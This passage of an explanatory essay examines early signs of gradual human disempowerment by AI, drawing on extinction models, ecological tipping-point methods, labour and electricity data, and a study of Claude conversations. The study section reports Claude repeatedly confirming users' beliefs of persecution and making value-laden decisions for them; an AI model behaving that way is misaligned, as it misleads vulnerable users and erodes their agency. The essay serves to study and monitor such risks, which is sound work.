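Barnett responded by separating two claims. The first is that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He called this clearly true and accepted the Neanderthals' extinction as evidence for it. The second is that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. He rejected this claim, which one extinction could not establish.

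Barnett and Grunewald both assumed more about the Neanderthals than the evidence supports. Nobody has found a Neanderthal whom modern humans clearly killed, so the case does not show that violence prevailed over trade. It does not test Barnett's lawful alternative either, because the two populations had no shared courts or property law, and nobody knows whether they traded regularly. Barnett himself called the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak", which undermines his use of them to support the first claim. The case does support Grunewald's narrower point that a population can vanish beside a newcomer that has no leader and no plan. In most models, modern humans contributed to the extinction, though not always by being better at anything.

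Trade may even have harmed the Neanderthals. *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) models Neanderthals who were physically better at getting food than modern humans. In the model, modern humans still won because they specialised and traded among themselves. This shows only that it could have happened that way, but it suggests that trade protects those who take part and can help them displace those who do not. AI systems that traded mainly with one another could leave people in the Neanderthals' position.

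Another economic model shows how much secure land would have helped. In *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022), two populations divide a fixed area of land. A number between 0 and 1, φ (phi), sets how closely the division follows their numbers:

land of group 1 / land of group 2 = (size of group 1 / size of group 2)^φ

If φ is 0, each group keeps half of the land however small it becomes. If φ is 1, a group with a tenth of the people has a tenth of the land. Suppose that one group has a 10 percent advantage in the model's combined measure of hunting and fertility, and that land and labour matter equally for getting food:

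| φ | Final size of the stronger group, relative to the weaker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 6.7 times |
| 1 | The weaker group dies out |

A φ of 0 works like a perfectly enforced property right and lets the weaker group survive at nearly the size of the stronger one without any trade. But Chu takes the formula from economists' models of conflict, in which each side holds what it can win. The model does not explain why a growing population would leave half the land to a smaller one.

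## What early signs would show, and what do they read now?

Votes and property can protect people from gradual displacement only if people notice it while they still have both. Even a careful census can miss a population decline, and a loss of influence is harder to detect, so researchers have begun to ask what they should measure instead of population size.

### What makes a sign useful

An early sign is useful if it changes while people can still reverse the process. In ecology, a species with an extinction debt looks healthy long after its decline has become likely. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, refers to theories that people who give up too many decisions eventually lack the skills, institutions and political standing to take them back. A good sign would track whether people still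 have these, because the loss of control becomes permanent only once they are gone.

The sign also has to distinguish displacement from ordinary automation. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI is not a permanent loss if people can still change the arrangement. The number of tasks AI performs is therefore weak evidence by itself. We can learn more from where the workers it replaces go and what they earn there.

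Growth can also hide the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with apparent prosperity. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from 90 percent to 30 percent. Their income still more than triples, and wages and spending could set records every year. Shares and recovery times are therefore better signs than totals.

Eight signs meet at least some of these conditions:

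| Sign | What displacement would look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share and consumption share | Both keep falling, in good years and bad | The labour share recovers, or household spending keeps pace with output |
| Hiring of new entrants | Firms in many occupations stop taking on beginners | Young people find other work at similar pay |
| Jobs after downturns | Each recovery restores fewer of the lost jobs | Jobs return as fast as they used to |
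| State revenue from work | Taxes on pay shrink as a share of revenue | Taxes on pay remain the main source |
| Electricity and land prices | They outgrow pay for many years | New supply brings them back down |
| Decisions without human review | They spread to matters that are hard to undo | People often overrule AI, and the outcome changes |
| Culture made by AI | People choose to spend more of their time on it | It piles up with hardly any audience |
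| Running services without AI | Staff take longer each year to restore service by hand | Staff restore it quickly |

### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have a general method for detecting trouble early, which Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. It looks for an approaching tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state by itself. Near such a threshold, the forces that push the system back after a small disturbance become weak, so it recovers more slowly. If a disturbance moves a population away from its normal size by x₀, the remaining gap after t years is roughly:

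x(t) = x₀e^(−λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the recovery rate. Half of the gap closes in ln(2)/λ years, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

The competition equations behave in this way. In the worked example, the weaker population dies out if both competition coefficients exceed about 0.83. Below that value it survives, but it takes longer and longer to recover from a small setback:

| Both coefficients | Normal size of the weaker population | Years to recover half of a small loss |
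|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 935 |

Researchers can also look for slow recovery in ordinary fluctuations. If the recovery rate λ is 0.5 a year, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next is about 0.61. If λ falls to 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.95, and the variance becomes nearly seven times as large because each new shock adds to what remains of earlier ones. Dai and colleagues tested this on yeast that has to cooperate to digest its sugar (*Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse*, 2012). As they increased the share of each culture removed daily, its fluctuations became larger and lasted longer before it collapsed.

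Outside the laboratory, the method raises many false alarms. Variance also rises if the shocks get bigger. Short records are unreliable too. With 20 yearly readings and a true correlation of 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.18. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that sometimes collapsed by chance, without approaching a tipping point. Among those that collapsed, the usual warning signs often appeared anyway. Testing a sign only on past collapses, including the Neanderthals', therefore makes it look more reliable than it is.

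The method can also miss a real decline. People might lose influence steadily, with no tipping point to detect.

### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems they discuss. For the economy, they would track the labour share and add an "AI share" of output, separate from labour and capital. They would also measure how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

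For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the widely consumed content is made by people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are. They would also test how well AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively and invent ideologies. Their political measures include how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

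They would also watch the links between systems, for example by tracking how much AI contributes to lobbying. If AI companies were using their profits to buy political influence, and that influence was raising their profits, measures of each system alone might look harmless for some time.

Many of these proposals lack a baseline. Laws were already long and hard to read before AI, so a longer tax code would not show that AI had taken over. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for how well a system serves people, and they list how to tell helpful AI from harmful displacement as an open research question. A website, *Tracking AI Influence*, has started to gather such indicators, but nobody yet produces the data for several of the proposed measures.

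### Pay and spending

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labour share at 53.0 percent of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, also fell to 49.6 percent in that quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

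These two figures measure different things, and Kulveit and colleagues use yet another definition for a third figure, about 60 percent for over a century. The levels therefore can't be compared with each other, and only the trend within each series is informative.

The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour. In the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1 percent. Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after inflation, so an hour's pay bought more than it had a year earlier. If firms' prices and consumer prices rose equally fast, the labour share still fell by about 1.1 percent of its own value, or 0.6 percentage points.

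AI can't have started this decline. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000. It has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since then. The latest year's fall was a little faster, which is consistent with an effect of AI but also with the older causes economists usually discuss, such as weaker unions, competition from imports and the growing power of large firms.

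Revisions are large enough to matter. The bureau first reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026. It then revised its data back to 2021, after which the record low was 53.0 percent, so the second-quarter figure must have gone up. The bureau will revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

Household spending, by contrast, has not shrunk as a share of output, which it should do if production were shifting from people's needs to AI's. It was still 70 percent of the American economy in the third quarter of 2025, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Consumer spending pushes US economy up 4.4% in third quarter*, the same share that Kulveit and colleagues use as their baseline. Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) also credits that quarter's growth mainly to consumers.

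Investment in AI did add a lot to growth that year. GlobeSt's *Consumers Carried the US Economy in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related spending accounted for just under 40 percent of growth in the first three quarters. But much of the equipment was imported, and imports do not count towards a country's output, so the true contribution was smaller.

The consumption share can show whether the economy still serves some people, but not how many, because it counts a billionaire's yacht and a cleaner's groceries alike. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) notes that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth and the richest tenth hold 59 percent. If pay collapsed and owners spent their profits, the consumption share could stay at 70 percent while most people had little to spend.

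### New workers and lost jobs

Employers who need fewer people can hire less without dismissing anyone, just as many American farmers stopped breeding horses before they sent them to slaughter. Hiring of beginners should therefore fall before total employment does.

Total employment shows little sign of displacement. A headline in the International Business Times reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades. Job growth had also picked up by the autumn of 2026, though the monthly figures vary widely. *3 Things NCCI Is Watching in the Economy* (2026), from an organisation that collects workers' compensation insurance data, reported average growth of 137,000 jobs a month over the latest three months it covered, up from 28,000 over the previous three.

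Companies' explanations for layoffs are a poor guide to AI's part in them. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or may use AI to cut jobs without mentioning it.

The evidence is less comforting for beginners. In July, Barr saw little evidence of job losses from AI across the economy, but some evidence that young workers were finding it harder to enter certain occupations. A weak economy also hurts beginners first, because firms that expect slow growth stop hiring before they start firing. *5 Questions with Stephen Cooper on NCCI's Quarterly Economics Briefing* (2026) describes 2025 as the slowest year for job growth outside a recession in more than two decades. To attribute this difficulty to AI, researchers would have to show that beginners fared worse in occupations AI can do than in similar ones it cannot, and that the gap persisted once hiring picked up.

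AI might also help beginners. In an experiment that Barr describes, college-educated professionals using AI finished writing assignments in 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. The people who had done worst without AI improved the most. If firms responded by hiring more inexperienced staff, that would count strongly against displacement. But they may just as well decide they need fewer people. The experiment measured performance, not hiring, so it cannot show which they would do.

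Barr also argues that technology creates jobs nobody had imagined, and cites an estimate that 12 million Americans work full time as social media influencers. That would be about one American worker in fourteen, which is hard to believe.

In February, Barr outlined a more worrying possibility, which HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) describes as a future in which productivity accelerates while AI sidelines many workers. The third quarter of 2026 looks a little like this, since output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at only 0.1 percent. But a boom caused by machines replacing people should push productivity growth well above normal, and over the whole year it was 2.1 percent, slightly less than its average since 1947.

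### Do jobs come back?

In recent simulations, Neanderthals survived many cold periods but disappeared when they could no longer return to the land they had lost. Similarly, a recession may reveal more about people's place in the economy than a good year does. Firms that lay off staff in a downturn have to decide afterwards whether to rehire people or buy AI.

Past recessions show that this sign could easily mislead. American employment took about two and a half years to regain its earlier peak after the recession of 1990, four years after that of 2001, and more than six after the one that began at the end of 2007. Someone applying the ecologists' method in 2014 might have concluded the job market was close to a tipping point. But after the pandemic recession of 2020, employment recovered in a little over two years.

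The United States has had no recession since then, so nobody knows how employers who could use today's AI agents would behave in a recovery. Until the next recession, researchers can follow workers who leave individual industries exposed to AI, such as call centres.

These workers' next jobs matter more than the number of jobs the industry loses. Ordinary automation would also move them into other work, but we would expect the new jobs to pay less if people were retreating into a narrower niche. If the same workers had to move again within a few years, for still less pay, the case for displacement would be much stronger.

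### Taxes on work

If states could come to depend on AI for revenue as oil states depend on oil, it makes sense to track how much of their revenue comes from work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), overstates the comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but most Saudis and Omanis do not. The worry about states depending on AI revenue does not rest on that claim.

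Governments still depend largely on taxing work. Personal income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and taxes on company profits about a tenth. Personal income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, so the share that comes from pay is smaller. The European Commission's annual figures separate taxes on labour from taxes on capital more carefully, and taxes on labour have long provided about half of all tax revenue in the European Union.

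This sign will probably change later than the labour share. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and pay 30 percent of it in tax, while owners receive 40 percent and pay 15 percent. Work then provides three-quarters of tax revenue. If workers' share of income falls to 40 percent, work still provides 57 percent of the revenue, but total revenue falls by an eighth. The government would then need to tax owners more, which would further reduce work's share of revenue.

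A token tax would have the same effect. *Position* recommends passing one early, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support people's participation in important industries. Either policy could protect people's incomes while making this sign look worse. A falling share of revenue from work is therefore alarming mainly if citizens also lose their say over how the government spends the money.

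### Electricity and land

High electricity prices near data centres would show direct competition for a resource. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., pays power stations to promise to be available when demand peaks. The price of that promise rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $329 for the year starting in June 2026, the highest the rules allowed. PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase.

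This is the clearest sign so far of AI taking something that people also need. It is still a small part of what households pay, and PJM expected the latest increase to add only 1 to 5 percent to some customers' bills. Prices also rose before suppliers had time to build new power stations. If prices fall once those open, the competition was temporary, but if they stay high for ten years despite heavy construction, something is limiting supply and households will keep losing out to data centres.

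The most useful measure for land is how many hours a person has to work to rent an acre for a year. An acre of American cropland rented for about $160 in 2025, according to the Department of Agriculture, which is less than five hours of average pay. AI is nowhere near pricing people off farmland. A rise to 50 hours would be a serious warning, even if wages had doubled. Sites next to data centres can cost far more than farmland, but they are too scarce and specialised for their prices to be much of a guide to the food supply.

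### Who makes the decisions?

Moon and Boudreaux found no widely accepted measure of how far AI has eroded human decision-making. They suggest measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a question, and a minimal one would stop being decisive if it lost any member.

A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way to choose three members. If all five members are people and AI systems replace them one at a time, the number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to four, then to one, then to none. After the third replacement, the AI systems can also decide without any person's agreement. The people lose most of their independent power in the first two replacements, which remove nine of the ten all-human coalitions.

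AI can also gain influence without a vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. If an AI system cuts a thousand job applications to ten, the human committee that makes the final choice never sees 99 percent of the applications. Counting votes would miss this influence unless the shortlist were also counted as a decision. A person may also formally review AI's choices and approve them all. Recording how often reviewers change the outcome would help, although a low rate could mean that they are careless or that the AI is usually right.

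Nobody collects such figures across an economy. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on people's growing mental dependence on AI, also calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect companies to find ways around such rules when delegating to AI is profitable. Regulators could hardly detect this without records of who made each decision.

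### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest body of evidence on people handing decisions to AI concerns private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it make decisions that depend on their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated each of these risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers could rarely tell what a user truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

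The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one pattern, Claude kept confirming users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and apparently sent them word for word.

Risk varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

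Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. In 0.018 percent, users had typically sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Many cases probably go uncounted, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

The ratings could also be wrong in the other direction. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Even a low error rate can distort the measured rate of a rare event. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of a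 rate of 0.076 percent.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially from about June 2025, though their share stayed below 10 percent. The rise may reflect new models, more trusting users or a change in who sends ratings, but the researchers could not separate these causes.

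Users also gave potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies trained their models on such ratings alone, they might select for assistants that make people's decisions for them. The researchers tested one model that scores answers during training and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged this behaviour.

The logs of one assistant cannot show whether humanity is losing influence. They cover separate conversations, so researchers can't follow a user over time, and other assistants attract different people. Letting Claude write a break-up message also doesn't take away someone's vote or job. But Sharma and colleagues suggest how such delegation could contribute to a wider loss of influence: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams let AI make the value judgements, more of society's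 work will reflect values that nobody chose. To test that, researchers would need similar data from companies and ministries, where one delegated decision can affect millions of people.

### Music with few listeners

AI can produce more culture than people could consume, so the amount it makes is a poor sign of whether it is displacing humans. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they attract a small share of its streams.

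Even that small share overstates the demand. By Deezer's count, up to 85 percent of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, generally because someone had programmed machines to play them in order to collect the royalties. The fraud is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since machines both make the music and play it, though people still run the scheme and take the money.

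Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so their low share is partly the result of a policy that protects human musicians. Some AI tracks may also escape detection, and many human musicians may use AI for part of their work. A stronger test would compare Deezer with a service that recommends AI music freely. For now, the low share suggests that people still prefer music by people, at least when they know which is which. Music may not be typical, because fans often care about the artist, while few people care who wrote a product description.

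### Could people manage without AI?

One sign to watch, suggested by Lo and Zhao's model, is how well AI can repair itself compared with how well people can repair it. Another is how well people could run hospitals, power grids and food supplies if AI failed or they switched it off. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary experts and institutional knowledge.

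Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowerment when sailors forget how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. The loss would matter if the satellites failed and nobody on board could navigate without them.

Skills can disappear even if nobody is dismissed. If 4 percent of the people who can run a service by hand retire each year and nobody trains replacements, half of them will be gone after 17 years. The service would work normally throughout, so only a test of running it by hand would reveal the loss.

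In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that autopilots were weakening their skills. A hospital could similarly switch off its AI tools for a day each year, with backups ready, and record how long staff took to restore normal service. If that time grew over the years, the hospital would have a warning while it could still train more staff. Ecologists use the same approach when they reduce a population and watch whether it recovers.

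No country publishes results of this kind for its essential services. Some organisations practise for computer failures, but an hour-long drill that leaves the AI tools running elsewhere gives little evidence of whether people could do the work themselves for a month.

### Reading the signs together

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the shift to an economy of AI agents, because investment, adoption by firms, robots, electricity use and changes in work all appear in different statistics. But watching more signs makes false alarms more likely. If each of eight independent signs had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, at least one would go off in 57 percent of years, and three or more in only about 4 percent. The signs are not independent, however, because a recession could reduce hiring, tax revenue and spending at once. Alarms in unrelated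 areas, such as electricity prices and the number of reviewers who ever overrule AI, would therefore be more convincing than several from the job market.

In late 2026, the labour share and the hiring of young workers point towards displacement, but the labour share began to fall long before today's AI, and a weak job market could explain much of young workers' difficulty finding jobs. Electricity prices show real competition for power, which new supply may ease. Job growth, claims for unemployment benefits, household spending, tax revenue from work and music listening do not point to displacement so far. The next recession will be the first test of whether jobs return when employers can use capable AI agents instead. The most direct evidence of whether people could still reverse course would be economy-wide figures on decisions made without human review and on how well essential services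 would run without AI, but nobody collects them.
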